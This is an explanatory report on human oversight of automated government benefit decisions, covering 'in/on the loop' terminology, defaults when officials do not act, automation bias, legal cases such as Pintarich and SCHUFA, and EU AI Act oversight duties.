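# Human oversight of automated government decisions and who has the final say

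## What does it mean for a human to be in, on or out of the loop?

Human oversight of automated government decisions is the work officials do to check, correct or stop a computer system's decisions about benefits, permits and other public services. Agencies use such systems to grant, reduce, suspend and cancel payments, sometimes for thousands of people a month. Writers usually describe the official as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". These phrases come from engineering and weapons policy, and different authors mean different things by them.

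An automated decision is a result that takes effect for a person without an official having judged that case. A program that compares a claimant's declared earnings with tax records and then stops the payment itself has made an automated decision. Decision support is a score, flag or recommendation that an official should weigh before deciding. The same program gives decision support if it only adds the claimant's name to a caseworker's list.

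Neither term requires artificial intelligence. In a fixed-rule program, staff write the rules in advance and the computer applies them, for example by reducing a payment by a set amount if monthly income exceeds a threshold. A learned model derives its scoring from patterns in past cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, counts both kinds as automated decision-making in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One of the paper's examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients. Robodebt matched tax office income data against the income people had reported to the social security agency, without using machine learning.

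When a human is in the loop, no result takes effect until a person approves it. When a human is on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. When a human is out of the loop, nobody monitors the system or can intervene while it operates. A claimant whose payment is stopped this way may still have a remedy through internal review by the same agency or external review by an independent tribunal or court. Such a review does not put a human back in the loop, because it happens after the payment has stopped.

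An official overrides the computer by replacing its result in a single case, and the override rate is the share of computer results that officials change. The final decision-maker is the person or body whose decision stands unless a reviewer or court changes it. This is often a delegate, an official who exercises a legal power on behalf of a minister or agency head.

### Where the terms come from

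The loop was originally a circuit in a control diagram. A sensor reports the state of a machine to a controller, the controller sends an instruction to a motor or an arm, and the sensor picks up the effect. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how people operate underwater vehicles from a distance in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). They paid particular attention to supervisory control, in which a computer runs the circuit by itself for short periods while a person watches from elsewhere and occasionally steps in to steer or reprogram it.

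Their study is best known for a scale of ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The middle of the scale matters most for government payments. In Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's 2000 wording, the computer suggests a single course of action at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a restricted time to veto before the computer goes ahead, and at level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the person. An agency could run levels 5 and 6 on the same software with almost the same screen, and the outcome would differ only when the official did nothing.

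Researchers have since criticized the scale on two grounds. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) objects that it has only one dimension, so more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate and argues that designers should seek high levels of both. A benefits agency can do something like this by automating the whole calculation of a payment but still requiring a caseworker's signature before any cut. The more damaging criticism comes from Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that levels of automation predict human performance well enough to guide the design of complex workplaces. If they are right, knowing that a system is at level 5 reveals little about how well the person approving its output will do the job.

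*Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, set out the three terms used in the debate over autonomous weapons. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input or interaction. The US Defense Department issued its own policy the same year, with different labels. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the department's counterpart to "on the loop" was the "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", and that its broader term "autonomous weapon system" included the supervised kind. An official could therefore correctly describe the same weapon as autonomous or as under human supervision.

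The phrase changed meaning again when it entered European technology policy. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group used "in the loop" to mean that a human can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which it thought was often neither possible nor desirable. "On the loop" meant that a human can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system's operation. The group also used a third term, "human in command", to mean that a human can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its social and economic effects, and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online text on the same principles, repeats these definitions.

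These definitions differ from the weapons definitions. Suppose an agency's staff help set the rules of a benefits program and then watch its monthly statistics, but cannot stop an individual suspension. That could count as "on the loop" under the European guidelines, but it would fail Human Rights Watch's test because nobody can override the system's decisions. The European definition of "in the loop" is also looser. It requires the capability to intervene in each case, which an official with a short veto window arguably has.

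Military writers do not agree on one usage either. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) say that a person on the loop controls only the planning of the automation, and that only a person in the loop can start or stop it. By their definition, an operator who can halt an engagement is in the loop, though Human Rights Watch may classify the same operator as on the loop.

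From here on, this report uses "on the loop" in the Human Rights Watch sense, applied to payments instead of weapons. The system acts by itself, and a person watching it can intervene in a particular case. Staff who only helped design the system are not on the loop. "In command" is still a useful name for the minister or agency head who decides whether to run the system at all.

### What happens if nobody acts

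In *Humanwashing*, a critique of the loop vocabulary, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) observe that "on the loop" usually means that a human could intervene but need not. They want designers to ask, among other things, whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or only when someone tells it to. The answer determines the default, which in a benefits system is what happens to a person's payment or service if no official acts.

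Officials fail to act for ordinary reasons, such as being ill, behind with their work, or unsure about a case and waiting for a colleague's opinion. With a human in the loop, any of these delays holds up the proposed suspension and the claimant keeps receiving money, whereas with a human on the loop the suspension goes ahead.

The in-the-loop default does not always favour the claimant, though. It preserves the existing situation, so if a computer proposes to grant a benefit to a new applicant and nobody approves it, the applicant gets no payment. The default can also harm someone who is already receiving a benefit. Many agencies distinguish suspension, which stops a payment pending a check or a final decision, from cancellation, which ends the entitlement. If a system suspends payments automatically and leaves cancellation to a caseworker, the agency can truthfully say that a human decides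 every cancellation, but the claimant's payment has already stopped and will not resume until somebody reinstates it.

Wilson and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor. Sheridan's diagrams showed a real loop, in which instructions went out to the vehicle and information came back. A decision system draws its data from many places, and its results do not routinely flow back to any of them. In a benefits agency, the closest thing to feedback is the claimant's complaint, which arrives after the payment has stopped. Wilson and colleagues also point out that people who say "keep me in the loop" are asking for information and are not expected to act on it, so a manager who hears that staff are "in the loop" may picture people who receive reports. Their criticism is fair, but the terms are too common in law and policy to avoid, and defining them by the default removes much of the ambiguity.

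The default leaves open how much an official can do when the official does act. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify arrangements by that question, using a device from the mathematics of computation called an oracle machine. This is an ordinary program that can pause and consult an outside source, and here the outside source is the human. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if the program could go on to produce more than one output depending on the answer. Pressing an emergency stop does not count as producing an output. Three cases follow:

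- With no real queries, the arrangement is "trivial monitoring". The program computes a fixed function of its inputs, and the person can only prevent it from finishing.
- With exactly one real query, whose answer becomes the output, it is "endpoint action". In mathematical terms the program many-one reduces the problem to the human.
- With more than one real query, and possibly no limit on their number, it is "involved interaction", which corresponds to a Turing reduction.

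Chiodo and colleagues' example of trivial monitoring is a driver who can take or ignore the route a navigation program offers. By the same reasoning, a caseworker who can only accept or reject a proposed suspension is a trivial monitor, even in an agency where nothing happens without the caseworker's approval. If the caseworker can choose between suspending the payment, reducing it and leaving it alone, the arrangement is endpoint action. If the caseworker can correct an income figure, have the system recalculate and then query the new result, it is involved interaction. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, but that the outcome becomes harder to predict or explain the more often a person's judgement enters the computation.

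An agency's default can protect the claimant even when the official has little power, and it can work against the claimant even when the official has a lot. The word "loop" does not distinguish between these cases.

### Why approval turns into supervision

At a hypothetical agency, a system proposes 10,000 benefit suspensions a month. Of these, 8% are wrong, so 800 people would lose money they should keep if the suspensions went through. A reviewer needs 20 minutes to check a case properly, which involves opening the file, comparing the income records, reading any letters from the claimant and perhaps making a call.

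Checking all 10,000 cases at 20 minutes each takes 200,000 minutes, or about 3,333 hours. If a reviewer has 140 working hours a month for this task, the agency needs 24 reviewers, but it has five. Together, the five have 700 hours, or 42,000 minutes, which allows 4.2 minutes per case.

Whether 4.2 minutes is enough depends on what the reviewer has to judge. In the EDPS's traffic camera example, confirming that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. A reviewer at the invented agency could confirm in four minutes that the name and amount on the screen match the file. The reviewer would need longer to work out whether a lump sum in the tax data was wages, back pay or somebody else's income, but would probably have to do so to catch a wrong suspension.

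This agency formally has a human in the loop, since each suspension waits for a signature. But 92 of every 100 proposals are correct, so a reviewer who approves everything is usually right and keeps up with the queue. To a manager, that reviewer's figures look much the same as those of a careful reviewer who approves the 92 and rejects the 8. Approval becomes routine, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, encourages this habit. Once reviewers sign whatever appears, the system behaves as if it had a human on the loop, because a suspension goes ahead unless someone notices something unusual.

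The EDPS also says that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated. It calls this "quasi-automation", a term borrowed from the researcher Ben Wagner. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants agencies to presume that the system is operating autonomously and to build their oversight accordingly. Human Rights Watch had earlier applied similar reasoning to weapons. It counted a weapon with a human nominally on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was very limited, and it cited a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who supported such weapons but warned against an operator who was "merely a rubber stamp". Lawyers now use the term "meaningful human involvement" to mean that a person must consider the case and be able to affect the result, not merely sign it off.

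The EDPS's examples include a police tool in Durham, England, that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the tool. Their agreement is limited evidence of quasi-automation, because officers ought to agree with a tool whenever it is right. Poland's employment service is a better example because the EDPS can identify causes. Advisers had the authority to change a computer's classification of job seekers, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. The EDPS also reports that Robodebt staff had targets that rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and that many staff processed the notices without proper review.

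The hypothetical agency could resist this slide by requiring the full 20 minutes for each case. Its five reviewers would then review 2,100 cases a month and leave 7,900 unreviewed. The default for unreviewed cases would determine what happens to those 7,900 people. The figures below assume that reviewers pick cases at random and that a proper check always finds any error.

| Each month | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
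| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases with a proper check | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Wrong suspensions the reviewers catch | 168 | 168 |
| Cases without a check | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| Effect on those without a check | Payment continues | Payment stops |
| People who wrongly lose their payment | 0 | 632 |
| People who wrongly keep their payment | 7,268 | 0 |

The staff, software and number of checks are the same in both columns. With a human in the loop, the shortage of reviewers affects the agency. It keeps paying 7,268 people it should have suspended, and its backlog grows by 7,900 cases a month, to nearly 95,000 after a year. With a human on the loop there is no backlog, but the shortage instead affects the 632 people a month who are wrongly suspended.

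A finance ministry will notice the first column well before the second. Overpayments show up in the accounts and backlogs in management reports, but a wrongly suspended claimant shows up in neither until they complain. Hiring 19 more reviewers would solve the problem, but they would have to check an average of 12.5 cases to find each wrong suspension, which would take a little over four hours of staff time. Changing the default so that suspensions take effect automatically costs almost nothing. The agency gives the five reviewers a screen from which they can stop or reverse any suspension, and it can still tell the public that its staff oversee the system.

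## Who makes the decision in law when a computer produces the result?

When a government payment stops, the claimant's legal position depends on whether anyone made a decision and, if so, who made it. A tribunal normally needs a decision to review, and a court needs to know which office had the power to make it. Both questions were easy to answer when an official wrote the letter stopping the payment. Legislatures and courts have answered them in several ways for results that a program produces, and some of the answers conflict.

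### From statute to official

Parliament gives a public power to the holder of an office, such as a minister, the secretary of a department or a tax commissioner. The statute often sets out what the office-holder must believe before using the power. Under section 8AAG of Australia's Taxation Administration Act, the Commissioner of Taxation may remit (cancel) interest on a late tax debt only if satisfied that a ground in the section applies, such as special circumstances that make it fair and reasonable to do so.

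No commissioner could read every such request, so the Commissioner has delegated the power to the Deputy Commissioners, and more junior officers can have authority to use it in a Deputy Commissioner's name. In law, a delegate decides in their own right, whereas an authorised officer's decision counts as the Deputy Commissioner's. The Carltona principle in English law, named after a 1943 case, similarly makes a civil servant's decision legally the minister's own.

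If a statute lets a minister delegate a power to "an officer", the minister cannot delegate it to a program, which holds no office and is not a legal person. A program also cannot be "satisfied" that something is fair. The Australian barrister Hogan-Doran, in *Computer says "no"*, includes authorisation and review among the difficult questions that arise when a non-human agent decides. Decision support formally avoids these questions because an official still holds the power and signs the result. They remain when the decision is automated, and legislatures have mostly responded by providing for computer decisions in the statute.

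### Treating the output as the Secretary's decision

Australia uses deeming, in which a statute treats one thing as if it were another. *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021), a set of slides by the law firm HWL Ebsworth, reproduces section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999. The first subsection lets the Secretary of the department arrange for the use of computer programs, "under the Secretary's control", for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. Under the second, a program's decision is "taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". The *Social Security Guide*, the manual of the benefits agency, Services Australia, still lists the section.

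If a program cancels a payment overnight, the law treats the Secretary as having cancelled it, even though the Secretary has never heard of the claimant. This fiction helps the claimant as well as the agency. Because there is a decision and a decision-maker, the claimant has something to take to review, and the agency cannot easily disown the result as a computer fault.

Deeming a computer's decision to be the Secretary's does not make it lawful. If the program applies the wrong income test, the Secretary has made an unlawful decision, possibly in several thousand cases. Section 6A was in force while Robodebt ran, and a Royal Commission still found that scheme unlawful in 2023. The section also leaves open what "control" means, so a claimant might argue that the Secretary does not control a learned model if a supplier runs it and nobody in the department can inspect or change it.

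Deeming also does not determine how much power any human has. For example, an Australian aged care delegate is the decision-maker in law but is not allowed to change the computer's result. Some deeming provisions deal with errors directly. A provision for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, reproduced by AustLII, treats the program's action as the chief executive's but lets the chief executive substitute another if satisfied that the computer's was incorrect. Section 6A contains no such power, so correction depends on the Act's other provisions. British social security law relies less on legal fiction, allowing a computer to make the decision itself provided that an officer is responsible for the computer's operation.

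In its consultation paper *Use of automated decision making by government*, Australia's Attorney-General's Department counted 46 Acts that authorise automated decisions. Some only give the authority, while others add safeguards. The department acknowledged that the Royal Commission had strongly criticised this piecemeal approach.

### A tax letter that was not a decision

Where no statute deems a computer's output to be someone's decision, a court has to work out what counts as a decision. Australia's Full Federal Court did so in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a case about a tax debt.

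Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late, and in November 2014 he owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest. The request went to an officer, Ian Celantano, who spoke to Pintarich by phone in early December. Celantano wrote in his note of the call that Pintarich should pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked for the arrangement in writing to show his bank.

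Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter to Pintarich and sent it from another location without Celantano reading it first. According to the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and this "payout figure" included an estimated amount of interest. The bank relied on the letter to lend Pintarich the money, and he paid on the due date. The tax office then told him that it was still considering the interest. In May 2015 it refused to cancel most of the interest and demanded $344,604.90. A year later, after further requests, it cancelled part.

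Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest by sending the letter, and could not use it a second time. All three judges agreed with him that the letter was an agreement that the lump sum would clear the whole debt, but he lost by two to one.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. They took this test from a 1999 refugee case about when a tribunal member's signed decision became final. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He thought he had no authority to cancel so much because an internal policy set a limit of $75,000 for officers at his level, though his legal authority had no monetary limit. Nobody else had considered the request either, so there was no decision.

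The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair and might make official letters less dependable. But they said the circumstances were unusual and unlikely to recur often, and that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion. They also said the test described what decisions generally involve and might not apply to every issue. They distinguished an earlier case in which a council granted one of two competing applications for a beach polo tournament. Both applications were for the same beach at the same time, so granting one meant rejecting the other, and the court found that the council had impliedly refused the other application without considering it separately.

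Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the requirement of a mental process was fast becoming "an artefact of the past", since departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano had the authority, the request was on his desk, and he meant to send a letter about it. Kerr saw no difference between this and an official dictating a letter, getting it back with a mistake and signing it unread. He thought that if an agency could renounce such a letter by pointing to what its officer had been thinking, everyone would be left uncertain, including the bank. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare.

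Kerr's objection is the stronger one for people who deal with agencies, because they can see the letter but not the officer's thoughts. But the majority's ruling stands, as Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that the High Court refused leave to appeal because the taxpayer's prospects were too weak.

Pintarich is not a ruling on automated decisions in general, though it is sometimes treated as one. The system wrote a letter but did not assess the request, and no deeming clause applied. A clause like section 6A supplies the decision that the majority could not find, at least if the program produced a result on the matter in question. The majority's test also requires very little thought. If Celantano had read the letter, agreed with it and sent it, he would presumably have made a decision, however briefly he considered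 it. An official who spends ten seconds approving a proposed suspension has probably made a decision in this sense, though perhaps not a lawful one.

### Limits by type of power

German law focuses more on the agency than on the individual officer. An administrative act is a measure that an authority takes in an individual case. For benefits, *SGB X*, the tenth book of the Social Code as published by the employment agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit), normally requires a written act to carry the signature or name of the head of the authority or someone acting for the head. An act produced with automatic equipment can omit both, as long as the claimant can tell which authority issued it.

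Some German scholars have raised much the same doubt as the Pintarich majority, arguing that a fully automated act contains no declaration of intent because no human takes part. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) describe this argument in *Germany*, a survey of the country's law on automated administration. They answer that German law already recognises approvals that arise when an authority stays silent past a deadline, and these do not depend on anyone's intention either.

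The main restriction is on which powers an authority can automate. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), which took effect in 2017, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of appreciation (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). Discretion is a choice about what to do once the facts meet the legal test. A margin of appreciation is latitude in judging whether the facts meet it, and courts review that judgment only in part.

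Broadcasting fees and vehicle registration are two of the few working examples of fully automated decisions. Under Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, a regional broadcaster can issue fee notices automatically, but only where it has no discretion or margin of appreciation.

The line between decisions that can and cannot be automated is hard to draw. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point out that a law may leave an authority no discretion and still depend on a phrase such as "prevailing public interest", which courts can fully review but a program can hardly apply. An authority may also formally have discretion but only one lawful option in the case at hand, and automation may then be lawful. If an authority automates a decision without the required legal basis, this does not necessarily help the person affected. Scholars generally regard such an act as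 unlawful but not void, and a court may disregard the breach as an error of form. If the program made a choice that required discretion, the defect is more serious and could make the act void.

Most people who depend on benefits fall under section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which sets a looser test than section 35a. An authority can automate an act completely unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Section 31a does not expressly ban automating discretion or require a further law for each type of decision. But the authority must take account of relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automatic procedure would miss. If a claimant writes that last month's lump sum was back pay, for example, the answer should address that. The tax code has a similar test, but it also lets taxpayers use a special section of the return to ask for an official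 to examine their case. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that the other two codes do not specify how to make such a request.

Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, depend less on the category of power. Under its amended Administrative Procedure Act, an authority can decide a matter automatically if the matter needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. An official can therefore judge whether an illness limits someone's ability to work, for example, and leave the calculation and the notice to the program. The program must follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance from the applicable law, so it cannot be a model that learned its criteria from past cases. The person must also be able to demand rectification free of charge, unless the decision gives them everything they asked for.

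The German and Finnish approaches both protect judgement by reserving it for officials, but neither does much to ensure that officials exercise it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer observe that German law places few limits on decision-support systems, even though officials may come to accept their recommendations uncritically.

Australia may adopt a limit of the same kind. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. On 7 September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which she presents in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). According to the summary on the parliamentary tracker OPAX's page *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would prevent agencies from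 automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions.

### The official who always follows the score

Common-law countries already forbid officials from fettering a discretionary power, which means binding themselves in advance to decide every case the same way. Officials can adopt a policy, but they must stay willing to consider whether a particular case calls for an exception.

In the leading English case, the Board of Trade had discretion to give grants for industrial equipment and a policy of refusing them for items costing less than £25. It refused a grant to British Oxygen, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, and the House of Lords upheld the refusal in 1970. Lord Reid reasoned that a large authority handling many applications will almost inevitably develop a policy so precise that it resembles a rule, and that this is lawful if the authority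 will listen to anyone with something new to say.

A score can work like such a policy. Suppose the law provides that an agency "may" suspend a payment if it suspects fraud, and an official does so whenever the computer's risk score exceeds 80. An official who reads each file, hears the claimant and agrees with the score every time has not fettered the discretion, even though the override rate is zero. But if the official has resolved to follow the score whatever the file contains, the official is no longer exercising discretion, and a court could set the suspension aside. A court could also do so if the official wanted to depart from the score but a manager forbade it, which courts treat as the closely related error of acting under dictation.

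The rule does not apply if there was never any discretion. If a statute requires the agency to stop a payment once income passes a threshold, an official who always does so is obeying the law. The claimant's argument in that case is that the income figure is wrong.

Proving a fetter is difficult, because the claimant has to show what the official was or was not willing to consider. A long run of decisions that match the score suggests a fetter, but an accurate score would produce the same pattern. Better evidence would be an instruction to staff to follow the score, a screen with no option to disagree, or a reply that ignores everything the claimant wrote. A learned score also puts the claimant in a worse position than British Oxygen, which knew about the £25 limit and could argue against it. A claimant who does not know why their score is 83 will struggle to explain why their case is exceptional.

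Fully automated systems raise the same problem, and deeming may not solve it, because section 6A establishes whose decision it is but not how the Secretary must use a discretion. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises Australian departments on instructing the government's legislative drafters. It warns that Senate committees will examine whether a proposed system would make discretionary or evaluative decisions, and whether it could fetter a discretion by "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria" where each case needs a decision on its merits. This scrutiny takes place before a law passes, when the problem is easiest to fix, so it does not address older clauses as broad as section 6A.

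### When the score is the decision

European data protection law reaches some of these officials by another route. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that meets three conditions:

- There is a decision about the person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.
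- It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Stopping a benefit plainly meets the third condition. If all three conditions are met, the decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will nearly always need legal authorisation, because it has no contract with the claimant and consent means little from somebody who needs the money. For decisions based on contract or consent, the article itself guarantees at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. For decisions authorised by law, the authorising law has to supply the safeguards. Further restrictions apply to the use of sensitive data, such as health information.

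The word "solely" seemed to give agencies a simple way to avoid the article. An agency could have an official sign each result and then argue that the decision was not solely automated.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice made that argument much weaker in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts, and sells them to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and said that its clients made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

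The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA could escape Article 22 because it refused nobody, while the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also treated the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

In Pintarich, the Australian majority found no decision because no human had reached a conclusion, whereas the European judges in SCHUFA found one at a point where no human was involved. The two courts were answering different questions. Pintarich concerned whether an officer had used a statutory power, while SCHUFA concerned whether a person could claim a protection. A score can therefore be a decision under the GDPR without being an exercise of the agency's legal power, which may still require an official's signature.

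The hypothetical agency's system proposes 10,000 suspensions a month without human involvement, and 92% of them are correct. If the agency's five reviewers approve 9,950, a proposal leads to a suspension 99.5% of the time. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the proposal is then probably the decision, and Article 22 applies even though reviewers sign it off. The agency would need a law that authorises automated suspensions and contains suitable safeguards. Without one, even the 9,200 correct suspensions would breach the GDPR.

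The result is less clear if the reviewers approve only the 9,200 correct proposals. They still follow the computer 92% of the time, and a court might call that drawing strongly on it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report a similar criticism. The test used to be whether a human took part, which had a definite answer. It is now how much the human's contribution mattered, which may be hard to prove, and the critic thinks this weakens legal protection. The objection is reasonable, but the old test was definite mainly because agencies could satisfy it with a signature. The more useful evidence is what the reviewers looked at besides the proposal, and whether it ever changed the outcome. Britain has since rewritten its version of Article 22 around "meaningful human involvement".

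Austria's Supreme Administrative Court did not limit SCHUFA to cases where one organisation produces the score and another uses it. The argument for that limit is that when an agency does both, the claimant can demand an explanation from the agency itself. Later in December 2023, the court considered a system that the public employment service had planned to use to sort job seekers by their predicted chances of finding work. A lower court had held that Article 22 did not apply because advisers would take the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling in light of SCHUFA and sent the case back for findings on how far the prediction would determine what the advisers did.

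In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court held that people subject to such a decision can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough. The explanation could, for example, show how different data would have changed the result. Once an agency's score counts as a decision, a claimant can use this right to find out why the score was 83, which would also help with an argument about fettering.

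In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new wording for Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that needs the approval of the European Parliament and the Council. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to certain decisions with a list of situations in which an organisation may take them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lenders and insurers stand to gain most from that change. The phrase "based solely on automated processing" would remain, so the Court's interpretation of it in SCHUFA would still apply. A benefits agency would still need a law that authorises the automation and protects the claimant.

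## What do the rules on human oversight require?

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when humans contribute too little to a decision. It contains almost nothing about what an official who does take part must know or be able to do. Newer rules in the EU, Britain, Canada and the United States are more detailed. They differ on whether a person must approve every case, and none sets a standard for how many mistakes an overseer should catch.

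### Which benefits systems are high-risk in the EU

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which entered into force in 2024, places human oversight duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk. Point 5(a) of that list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

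A system can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. The European Commission gives two examples in *Essential Services*. One system recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit. The other looks for signs of fraud in applications and flags suspicious ones for a case handler, who judges whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission reasons that a flag determines whether an application faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal, so it can harm a claimant whom the case handler later clears.

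The Commission exempts some narrower tools, such as one that summarises medical reports for an official deciding a healthcare claim. The official must still review the relevant information in the reports before deciding, but a busy official may well rely on the summary instead. The tool could remain exempt even then, because classification depends largely on the intended purpose described by the provider (the system's developer). The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make providers responsible for assessing their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

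### What an EU overseer must be able to do

The Commission publishes the current text of the Act's main oversight rule as *Article 14*. It is mostly a rule about design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The deployer, which here is the benefits agency, must receive the system in a form that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

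- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

These rules do not require a person to approve each case. An agency can comply by having a human on the loop who can reverse individual results. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and migration. Article 14 does not require this confirmation before an agency stops someone's benefit.

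Article 14 also leaves open what should happen by default when a system is stopped. A factory robot is usually safe when it stops moving, but a safe state for a benefits system is less obvious. If the system suspends benefits, stopping it protects people it has not yet suspended but does not help those it already has. If the same system also renews payments each month, stopping it could cut off everyone. To protect claimants, an agency has to decide in advance which payments will continue when someone presses the stop button.

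The duty on automation bias is modest. The provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, which it might do with a warning on the screen or a page in the manual. An overseer could understand the warning and still approve everything.

### Who the agency must appoint

*Article 26*, also on the Commission's site, requires a deployer, here the agency, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A reviewer who can see that a suspension is wrong but needs a manager's permission to cancel it arguably lacks authority. The hypothetical agency's five reviewers, with 4.2 minutes per case, may have the competence, training and authority but not the support. The agency could reply that the same article leaves it free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

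The agency must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator). It must tell people that they are subject to the system. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. The agency must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These could help an auditor work out the override rate, but only if the system records both its output and what officials did with it.

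In July 2026 the EU relaxed its general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The separate duty to appoint competent and trained overseers remains in force, and its wording is unchanged in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

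Articles 14 and 26 do not require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. Outside bodies have a role in assessing Annex III systems only if the systems are biometric, so the provider of a benefits system assesses its own compliance. The provider can test whether the override button works, but it has little control over whether an official in another organisation will press it. The agency using the system does have that control, but Article 26 regulates whom it appoints as overseers, not how well they perform.

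### When the EU duties begin

Neither article applies to benefits systems yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed this to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Systems already on the market or in use before that date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing has changed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. An older benefits system could still run for another two years after that without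 meeting the oversight rules.

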